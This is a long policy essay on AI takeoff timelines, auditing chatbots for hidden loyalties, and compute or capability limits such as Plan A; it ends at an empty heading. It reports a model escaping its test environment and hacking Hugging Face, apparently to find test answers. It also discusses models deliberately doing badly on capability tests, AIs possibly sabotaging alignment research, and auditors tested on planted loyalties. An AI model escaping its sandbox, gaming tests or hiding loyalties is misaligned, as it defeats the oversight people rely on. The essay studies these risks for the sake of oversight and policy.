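Mathematicians can already check some results that they don't fully understand. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could comfortably check by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof that a computer could check step by step, so nobody has to trust the original program or go through the cases themselves. Because the computer checks every step, the proof would still hold if an AI with a hidden loyalty had written it.

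A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This works because people can state precisely what they want proved. They still have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they intend. In the four-colour theorem, for example, regions count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. If touching at a point were enough, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours.

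A weak checker can also test a stronger party by asking the right questions, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. For example, suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colour-blind person repeats this twenty times and the friend is always right, they can be confident that the balls differ, because a friend who was guessing would succeed only about once in a million attempts.

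Researchers have proved guarantees of this sort for some forms of debate and for some systems with a single AI. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the human's role in these proofs differs from the role of someone reviewing one model's answer. The proofs also require a question with a definite answer, and "Is this chatbot loyal to the public?" does not seem to have one.

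Parts of the question can be made precise. For example, a formal rule could require that swapping the two candidates' names in a question also swaps the chatbot's answers, with the same probabilities. But a fair chatbot should break this rule, because the candidates have different records and policies. Limiting the rule to invented debate answers, where the names shouldn't matter, would avoid this problem, but a chatbot could obey that version and still describe every issue in one candidate's terms. The rule also has to name the candidates, so it wouldn't reveal a loyalty to somebody nobody suspects. Proving even a simple rule for every possible conversation with a trillion-weight model may be far beyond current methods.

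A definition that covered every kind of loyalty would have to say what it means to serve someone's interests in situations nobody has imagined. Kokotajlo hopes AIs will help people design systems simple or transparent enough for such proofs. Until then, computers are more useful for checking narrower facts, such as whether the chatbot on sale is an exact copy of the one the auditors examined. This check is reliable at any speed, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is loyal to its users.

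### What people must certify first

AIs could take over much of the reading, the experiments and the search for suspicious changes. But people can't start by trusting the AIs' own assurances, since an auditor with a hidden loyalty could vouch for itself or its successor. People have to certify the first auditors by the slower methods they would use on any other model, by tracing the training record, testing the model and retraining it without suspect data. They should do this for several auditors with different origins, because one clean model doesn't protect against a flaw its makers overlooked.

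People also need to decide how to judge later auditors. That requires a large collection of models with planted loyalties, and evidence that auditors who succeed on those models can also find loyalties nobody planted. The collection would have to be one of the few things a very open system keeps secret, because later models might otherwise learn to recognise its contents. A group independent of all AI companies should probably hold it.

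A pacing limit would still be needed with AI auditors, but they might shorten the time it has to be strict. Once people had good auditors and good evidence of their error rates, they could let research move faster and tighten the limit again if the auditors started to fail. The hard part is getting the first auditors ready before AI-designed models replace the ones people understand. The university group needed a whole spring to trace one slant in one chatbot, and certifying that several auditors are free of every plausible loyalty would take much longer.

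## Working out how much time there is to check and to act

Whether people could certify the first AI auditors in time depends on how long a takeoff lasts, and forecasters disagree widely about that. After an audit, somebody still has to act on the result.

### How long a takeoff might last

Kokotajlo's guess of a few months to a year dates from August 2026, when he gave fully automated research an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. By November, he and his colleagues expected the takeoff to begin sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably become a superhuman researcher in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will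 arrive before 2028. These new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

An earlier start doesn't shorten the takeoff, but it leaves less time to prepare auditors while people can still follow how companies train their models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

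The main reason for the new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The exact figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic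 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence most useful for estimating how long a takeoff might last.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model missed by so much and reached no strong conclusion. After a miss that large, the model could easily be wrong again, in either direction.

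Another common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The tasks changed between the two estimates, so faster progress may not explain all of the difference.

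If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so on this trend they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027. We can't infer from this how long a takeoff would last, because a model that succeeds half the time on tasks with checkable answers may still be unable to run a research programme, and the trend could speed up or slow down once AIs do run one.

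### The feedback loop

In a software-driven takeoff like the one Forethought described in 2025, AIs keep improving their successors on the same chips. But new ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tom Davidson of Forethought says the key question is whether this cycle of AIs improving AIs can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

A small difference in the strength of the loop makes a large difference to the time available. Suppose that, once AIs have taken over research, the first doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes two months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about nine months. If each takes 20% more time, because ideas become harder to find more quickly than the AIs improve at finding them, ten doublings take more than four years. The first two months of progress would look the same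 in both cases.

In Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues used as one of their methods, superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if software alone can sustain the acceleration. AIs would fully automate research partway through that year, so the takeoff itself would last only months. But Davidson does not take it for granted that software alone is enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting automated research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

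Recent models have supplied much more research labour than he had expected, which strengthens the step in the loop from more capable AIs to more research. Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute. This counts against the most pessimistic views he has heard from economists about whether extra labour helps when the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. A shortage could still appear later, which he always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so AIs could not discover or use them without more chips.

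### Why progress might be slower

Some work takes time however many researchers do it. If an experiment takes a week to run, even a million AIs have to wait a week for the result, although they can run other experiments in the meantime. A better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until somebody trains a new model with it. These delays probably reduce the chance of a takeoff within a few weeks more than the chance of a slower one.

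More chips would help, but they arrive slowly. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply. This would take about six years at the rate they reported, 4.5-fold a year. Hardware growth therefore couldn't produce a three-month takeoff without much better software.

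Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, broadly accepts METR's findings but thinks people have drawn too much from them. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and many people who expect superintelligence to take longer already accept that such automation could come soon. They doubt that superintelligence would follow soon after, because an AI may need data from law, business or medicine that it can't generate by doing more AI research. Tadepalli also thinks extra compute for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up at Anthropic. If so, that part of the speed-up will last only as long as the company keeps adding chips.

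Models also have weaker judgement than their coding ability suggests. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning can improve a model quickly when a computer can mark the answers, but the choice of a new research direction is harder to mark.

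This weakness might slow a takeoff, but it would also make AI auditors worse. For example, an auditor might have to judge whether a chatbot describes every issue in one candidate's terms, and no computer can mark the answer. Outsiders would be worst off if AIs could improve other AIs by trial and error but couldn't yet tell whether a model is fair.

METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors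 was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the company's records.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

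If takeoff is slow by default, a pacing limit may never slow companies down. Plan A would allow superintelligence in about 2040, and Erdil's median date for full automation is around the same time, even if companies race at full speed. With takeoff that slow, people could check each generation of models as it arrived, and transparency might be enough to find most hidden loyalties without a limit.

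Even so, a 20% chance within about two years is a lot for a sceptic to concede. A limit that never slowed anyone down would still require inspectors and paperwork, and officials might be tempted to tighten it for bad reasons. Those drawbacks look small beside a one-in-five chance of a takeoff that nobody can check, provided the limit doesn't restrict slow progress.

### How many audits would fit

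METR's recent work suggests that a serious outside check takes weeks to months. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems needed three weeks. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took twelve weeks from start to publication. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, and METR published the results on November 5. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies a "multi-month multi-stakeholder process".

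The table compares these times with takeoffs of three lengths. The last column assumes that each takeoff contains five years' worth of progress at today's pace, spread evenly. Five years is only an illustration.

| Length of takeoff | Share taken by a three-week audit | Share taken by a twelve-week assessment | Progress during a three-week audit, at today's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve months | 6% | 23% | About 3½ months' worth |
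| Three months | 23% | 93% | About 14 months' worth |
| One month | 70% | Nearly three times the whole takeoff | About 3½ years' worth |

In a twelve-month takeoff, auditors could do seventeen three-week audits in a row, or four longer assessments, and change their methods as they learned. In a three-month takeoff, they could do four three-week audits or one longer assessment, which would come out in the last week. In a one-month takeoff, they could finish only one three-week audit, and by then the model they had audited would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

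These figures are optimistic, because they assume that auditors start on the first day with full access. Neither METR exercise included a search for a hidden loyalty, which would probably take longer. If progress sped up during the takeoff, audits would go out of date fastest near the end, when the models were most powerful.

Reviews can also start late. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give an early warning. A three-month takeoff that began on July 15 would have ended three weeks before the review appeared.

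AI auditors could do some, but not all, of this work much faster. Suppose four of the twelve weeks are spent on interviews, internal argument, legal review and the company's reply. Even if AIs did everything else instantly, the assessment would still take four weeks, nearly as long as a one-month takeoff. Total research transparency would help, because the auditors wouldn't have to negotiate access or wait for lawyers to redact their findings, but they would still have to agree on what the findings meant.

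More auditors could check more models at once, which matters if many companies release new ones. But hiring them wouldn't shorten a retraining run or let anyone start checking a model before it exists.

### Waiting for the facts about Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how slowly facts can come out when a company controls them. While OpenAI was testing its most advanced model, the model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI.

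Kokotajlo was already discussing the case in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on July 27 and 28. On August 3, he told Lawfare's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, that OpenAI seemed reluctant to publish details and was releasing them a few at a time. Frazier was still waiting for the reports from METR and Redwood Research and didn't know how much they would reveal.

Waiting a week or more for basic facts is normal after a security breach, and the company had to find out what had happened before it could explain it. But in a one-month takeoff, a week is nearly a quarter of the time available.

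This case was also easy for outsiders to detect and attribute. The victim, another technology company, noticed the attack and recognised that an AI was behind it. Kokotajlo explains that the attack was extremely fast and targeted cybersecurity datasets, whereas a human thief would have looked for something to sell. OpenAI did not dispute that its model was responsible. Users of a slanted chatbot would get no such warning, and its maker might deny the slant.

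Kokotajlo argues that if the public could have seen the whole incident, a much richer discussion would already have been under way. This seems right, because under total research transparency experts could have started examining the test records immediately, and OpenAI would not have controlled what they learned or when. In a fast takeoff, openness is most useful for removing this kind of delay, which comes from restricted access rather than the difficulty of understanding the systems.

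### From a finding to a remedy

Finding a hidden loyalty doesn't remove it. Suppose trustworthy AI auditors find a slant in the summer chatbot nine weeks before the election. The company disputes the finding, and a second team takes two weeks to repeat the tests. The regulator gives the company three weeks to respond, then orders it to withdraw the chatbot. The company appeals, and a court takes two weeks to reject it.

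That would be quick for most courts and regulators, but the order takes effect only two weeks before the election. If the chatbot would have swung 100,000 votes at an even rate over the nine weeks, it has already swung about 78,000. The company releases a new model every three weeks, so it has also released two more since the audit. The order may not cover them, and the auditors have to start again.

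People can decide faster in an emergency, but they tend to decide worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis running at ten times its real speed. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

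Some responses don't require a court. Users can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon, and an embarrassed company can bring back its previous model the same day. These quick remedies work best when the company cooperates or its customers have an alternative, but a soldier who reads a worrying report can't switch to another army's AI.

Governments could also save time by agreeing on the response in advance. A law could require a company to return to its last approved model as soon as two independent auditors report a serious slant, and leave the argument until afterwards. In the election case, this would cut the seven weeks to perhaps two. But false alarms, which are common with current methods, would take good models out of use. Politicians would also have to pass the law before the takeoff began, when the danger still seemed remote to many of them.

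Building a better model takes longer than withdrawing a flawed one, because the company has to find the cause of the problem, retrain the model and check it again, possibly more than once. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could align a superintelligence while going as fast as possible. He compares safety to seat belts and airbags, which add to the price of a car. In AI, safety may add time as well as expense, because a safer design might need a longer training run. When 80,000 Hours asked why companies couldn't fix such problems in a month or two, he answered that most things take more than three months, and that fixing these would probably take more than a year.

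### When a small lead becomes a large one

A delay matters more when the suspect company is ahead of everyone else. Cotra warns that if AI ability rises steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If some useful measure of their AIs' ability doubles every year, the leader's AIs are about 1.2 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as good. In the second case, the leader might be able to defend itself against any response that the follower, or a government relying on the follower's AIs, could organise.

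Kokotajlo adds that the leader would have a strong reason to use such an advantage quickly, because its competitors would eventually catch up. Countries could face the same temptation. In August, he estimated that American companies led Chinese ones by about six months, which would be long enough to cover most of the takeoffs he expects. If China's government learned in the third month of a takeoff that an American company's models were secretly loyal to the president, it might not have AIs capable of doing much in response.

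Openness would shrink such leads but not remove them, because competitors would still need time to train their own models with the leader's published algorithms. Competitors might also respond to an alarming discovery by copying it. A government that saw a rival's AIs rapidly becoming more powerful could decide it had no time for a court case and order its own companies to go faster.

### A president who wants control

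Openness is weakest when the person who should act on a finding also benefits from the AI's loyalty. Kokotajlo does not expect public scrutiny to stop a would-be dictator, who would be in this position. He still thinks openness and the spread of AI across many companies and countries are the most important protections against concentrated power to get right first.

Secrecy would still make things worse. Kokotajlo asks how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if the judges didn't know how the AIs were trained or what they were doing. A public record would give the court that evidence. But the court relies on officials to carry out its rulings, and if AIs loyal to the president had replaced enough of those officials, there might be nobody left to enforce a ruling.

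If auditors found the model's hidden loyalty while people still did most of the government's work, civil servants could refuse to install the model and Congress could cut off its funding. A few months later, the public might learn from the same finding only what had already happened. In a three-month takeoff, the first long assessment would be ready at about the time when people could no longer act on it.

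Kokotajlo suggests several further protections. Governments could pay every citizen a share of the wealth that AI creates, so that people kept some economic power after losing their jobs. Honest AI advisers could help voters recognise propaganda and notice when they were losing power. The United States and China could agree not to train AIs to be extremely persuasive. He says countries wouldn't have to get all of this right at the start, because they could negotiate the rest once a deal was in place and progress was slow. In a takeoff of a few months, they wouldn't have time for those negotiations.

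## Choosing what to limit and by how much

Governments that want more time for audits and negotiations have to decide what to slow down. They could limit the compute that companies use for research, the capabilities of their models, or the use of particular methods. They could also let companies go as fast as they like, as long as the companies pass a check before each step. Companies have already tried weak forms of these limits on themselves.

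### What companies did in 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but didn't ask for a slowdown now. The think tank IFP later put the number of signatories at over 1,300 and recommended that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

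Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the statement. This encouraged him because both had planned to race until recently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the world may have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it did smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Immediately after the incident,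 it had also stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later resumed some of this work under tighter controls.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most advanced work and survive. But each time, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what evidence would let it start again, while its competitors carried on. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When one company pauses for two weeks, the main effect may be that its competitors catch up by that much.

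### Throttles and safeguards

Kokotajlo distinguishes throttles from safeguards. A throttle limits progress directly, for example by cutting the compute available for research, while a safeguard, such as a rule that companies publish their training records, slows progress only as a side effect. The difference matters in a takeoff, although the AI Futures Project groups the two together when it compares plans.

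OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute that it covers. Kokotajlo guesses that research with a tenth of the compute would go about three times slower. By that rule, if monitoring added 20% to the compute needed for all of a company's research, the research would take about 9% longer, and a twelve-month takeoff would last about thirteen months. The extra month is worth having, but it is too short for one of METR's twelve-week assessments.

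A throttle adds time whether or not anybody uses it well, while a safeguard does some good even if it adds no time. Any delay a safeguard causes may shrink as AIs get better at complying. A safety report that takes staff a month today might take AIs an afternoon during a takeoff. A required check before each step is a safeguard, but it acts as a throttle whenever a company can't pass it, so it slows companies most when their systems are hardest to check.

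### Options for one country

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several limits that the US government could impose without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The project sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data to use after the pause.

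A less drastic rule would fix how companies divide their compute. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of 80% for customers and 20% for research. The project's more detailed version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Because of the publication requirement, regulators don't need to separate safety research from other research, when a lot of work is both. If a company used the published share to improve its models, its competitors would also benefit without paying for the research.

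Suppose a company now spends half its compute on research. The 80/20 rule would cut that research compute by a factor of 2.5, which by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb might stretch a twelve-month takeoff to about eighteen and a half months. If only 5% of compute were left for research, the takeoff might last three years. However, the project assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which shortens the three years to about 26 months.

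Percentage limits also become less restrictive as companies buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited by 80,000 Hours. A company growing at that rate under the 80/20 rule would regain its old amount of research compute in about nine months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount instead.

Another option is to limit which AIs can do AI research. The project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. This looks like the most useful of the simple rules for addressing hidden loyalties. Auditors would have nine months to study each model before it could help train a successor, enough time for thirteen three-week audits or three twelve-week assessments. The public would probably have been using the model for much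 of that time.

The nine-month rule also slows companies most when progress is fastest. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old research assistant is nearly as good as a new one, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming would lose little by accepting the rule. But somebody would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, and the rule wouldn't stop a company from selling a new model to an army.

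A government could instead set a ceiling on capability, measured by scores on an agreed set of tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests. According to the project, auditors could catch this by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped. Bans on particular methods, such as opaque reasoning, are more precise and don't restrict other research. But regulators can only ban a method they know about, and in a takeoff AIs might invent a substitute within weeks.

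The project's preferred option in theory is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The project's example is about 1% a month for each company, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

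The total risk depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for eighteen months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. That is close to the project's illustrative target of 40%, compared with 75% for a takeoff at full speed. But if the rules stretched the takeoff to thirty months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. A longer takeoff therefore needs a stricter monthly limit.

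The main attraction of a ceiling on risk is that it rewards companies for choosing safer designs as well as for waiting. Its main weakness is that nobody can check whether an assessor's risk estimate of 1% should have been 5%. Companies would press for low estimates, and the project concedes that a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Rules about compute are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, and it is easier to tell who has broken them.

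### Five plans, from fastest to slowest

Plan A is one of five broad strategies that the AI Futures Project thinks an American president might choose between in 2028 or 2029.

| Plan | What the United States would do | How much it would slow AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, the default | Race at full speed | Not at all |
| C, "burn the lead" | Slow down for safety, but stay ahead of China | By a few months |
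| B | The same, while holding China back with export controls, sabotage or, at the extreme, military strikes | By somewhat more than Plan C |
| A | Make a verified deal with China to scale up slowly and openly | By about ten years |
| S, "shut it all down" | Agree with China to stop creating new AIs, but keep using existing ones | By the most |

Plan C gives auditors little time. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A year would be enough for four of METR's longer assessments in a row, but Kokotajlo wants a couple of years just to develop the first honest expert-level AIs. Of the five plans, only A and S offer that much time.

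Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China make a deal. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. China might be more willing to copy a rule already in force, and American limits would slow Chinese companies in the meantime.

### Plan A's schedule

In the scenario, AIs can do some jobs by 2029 and would reach superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. After the deal, companies keep training better models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AIs match the top human experts in almost every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling.

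*Introducing Plan A* explains why the plan stops at expert-level AI. The alignment methods that more or less work on today's models might still work on expert-level ones. If they don't, guarded data centres and constant monitoring should contain an AI no cleverer than the best people. Neither protection would be reliable against a superintelligence.

During the pause, vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, but continue to make ordinary policy themselves. Going on to superintelligence requires still stronger evidence. The date is flexible, and *Introducing Plan A* suggests waiting until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

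A hidden loyalty would do the most damage at the handover, because an AI with the power to block a coup could also let one succeed. People would also be relying on the AIs' own advice about when to proceed. Before the handover, people should want much better evidence about hidden loyalties than anyone can produce today.

The plan's supporters also worry about going too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and New START, the last big nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Hidden projects would have more time to make progress, and ordinary hardware might eventually be good enough to train a dangerous AI. People would still face the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent.

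The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face incident and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

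### A limit tied to what auditors can find

Openness depends on auditors still being able to find a hidden loyalty in the newest models, but none of these limits directly measures that ability. A government could base the limit on it, letting companies raise a model's capability only as far as independent auditors had shown they could audit it.

To test the auditors, a group independent of the company would plant hidden loyalties in some copies of a new model, a different one in each. The auditors would get all the copies and their training records, without knowing which copies had been altered, and would have a fixed time to find the loyalties. They would pass if they found nearly all the loyalties and rarely reported one in an unaltered copy.

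Suppose the chatbot that people designed in the spring scores 100 on an agreed measure of capability. Auditors get twelve weeks to examine 60 copies with planted loyalties and 60 without. They find all 60 planted loyalties, which gives 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 5% of similar ones. They also wrongly flag two clean copies. The regulator accepts this result and lets the company train a model that scores up to 110.

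The company's AIs then design the summer chatbot, which scores 108. This time the auditors find only 41 of the 60 planted loyalties. The company can't sell the new chatbot, use it for AI research or train anything stronger. It could redesign the model so that people can follow its reasoning, or pay for better auditing tools and try again. If the auditors missed one loyalty on the next attempt, they would need a larger test, with about 95 planted loyalties, to show the same 5% miss rate.

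With twelve-week tests and ten-point steps, capability could rise by about 40 points a year, however quickly AIs could design new models. If AI auditors later passed the same test in two weeks, progress could safely go faster. People would know which copies had been altered, so they could mark the test without understanding how the auditors worked, but nobody can mark an estimate of catastrophic risk this way.

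The test has serious weaknesses. A planted loyalty may be easier to find than one that a skilled plotter mixed into every stage of training. The independent group could imitate the second kind, but only by repeating much of the training at great expense. The test would also need copies with planted misalignment, since auditors who are good at finding loyalties may be bad at finding accidental flaws. The company would have to train each new model before anyone could test it, so the steps between models have to be small and the data centre has to be secure.

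Auditors would probably fail such a test today. In AuditBench, an AI auditor with the best tool succeeded in only 58% of its attempts, and the models it examined were much simpler than a leading chatbot. Adopting the rule immediately would therefore amount to a pause. A government might do better to start with the nine-month rule, which doesn't require a large collection of altered models, and add the test once auditors had a realistic chance of passing.

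### Does Plan A settle too much in advance?

Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, criticizes Plan A and objects to having any grand plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, quotes him at length. He thinks the scenario stacks one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures based on them. He would rely on the trial and error that societies have always used, except in a few narrow areas of risk such as biosecurity.

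The authors reply that Plan A allows far more trial and error than a race does. Companies would have ten years instead of a few months to try different ways of aligning AIs, and outsiders could see all the results. They compare Plan A to the plan for the Normandy landings. Events soon diverged from that plan, but the invasion would have been hopeless without it.

This is a good reply about research, because people can't learn much from their mistakes in a three-month takeoff. It is weaker about institutions, because two rival governments may be stuck for years with a badly written treaty, while a company can abandon a bad training method in a week. That is a reason to try the simpler limits in one country first, as Kokotajlo now recommends.

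### Who would gain power

Krier also says the authors worry too much about companies and too little about governments, which have committed most of the worst abuses in history. Inspectors and monitoring equipment could help a government control its own citizens. The authors answer that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its sales with export controls. Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the president can already see, though Kokotajlo accepts that scrutiny alone wouldn't stop a would-be dictator.

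The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn asks who would decide when governments disagree. In the scenario, a training method is banned if most nations consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. In practice the United States and China would decide, and nothing in the arrangement ensures that they would decide wisely. Each would also have reason to hesitate to sign a deal with no agreed way to settle disputes.

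Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness and a slowdown would improve on the status quo even without one. He may be right, but that doesn't make the deal easier to sign. An audit-based limit would settle some disputes in advance, because the two governments could agree on the pass mark before they knew whose model would fail. They would still have to agree on who plants the loyalties and who looks for them.

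### What delay would cost

Many people hope that superintelligence will cure diseases and end poverty, and every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Plan A's supporters usually reply that the world would still change faster under the plan than most optimists expect. In the scenario, economies grow by about 85% in a year by the early 2030s, and *Introducing Plan A* imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. Those forecasts are very uncertain, and Krier considers the economics badly overstated.

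Delay may be worthwhile even if the forecasts are wrong. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points.

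The choice is easy for someone who thinks a race carries a 75% risk and Plan A a 15% risk, but close for someone who puts the risk of racing at 10%. At 10%, even a delay that removed all the danger would save only slightly more lives than it lost, and one that removed half the danger would lose more than it saved. People who disagree about delay may therefore care equally about the sick but disagree about how dangerous a race would be. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly, since they can still benefit from a cure that comes ten years late but not if humanity has died out.

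### Why not stop altogether?

Advocates of a full stop still consider a plan that leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe far too dangerous. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's plan, the commenter who wanted to ban new models also proposed restricting who may learn about advanced AI research, which is almost the opposite of total research transparency. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing results without permission would be a serious crime, as it is with some military radar technology.

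One of the plan's authors was open to tougher measures if they became politically possible, but objected that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It would also make the deal less stable, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without the other finding out.

Another participant wanted more than 25 years, partly so that people could use the time to become more intelligent. An author replied that greatly raising the whole world's intelligence was very unlikely even in 60 years. The authors would rather get help from expert-level AIs. If people can make those AIs honest, a full stop gives up the best researchers available. Otherwise, the AIs may sabotage the research that Plan A depends on, and stopping earlier would have been wiser.

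An audit-based limit would let the two sides cooperate before they settle this question. If auditors never learned to find planted loyalties in stronger models, capability would never rise, and advocates of a full stop would get most of what they want. Their remaining fear would be that officials would lower the pass mark after a few years of failed tests and complaints from angry companies.

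## Keeping a limit in force

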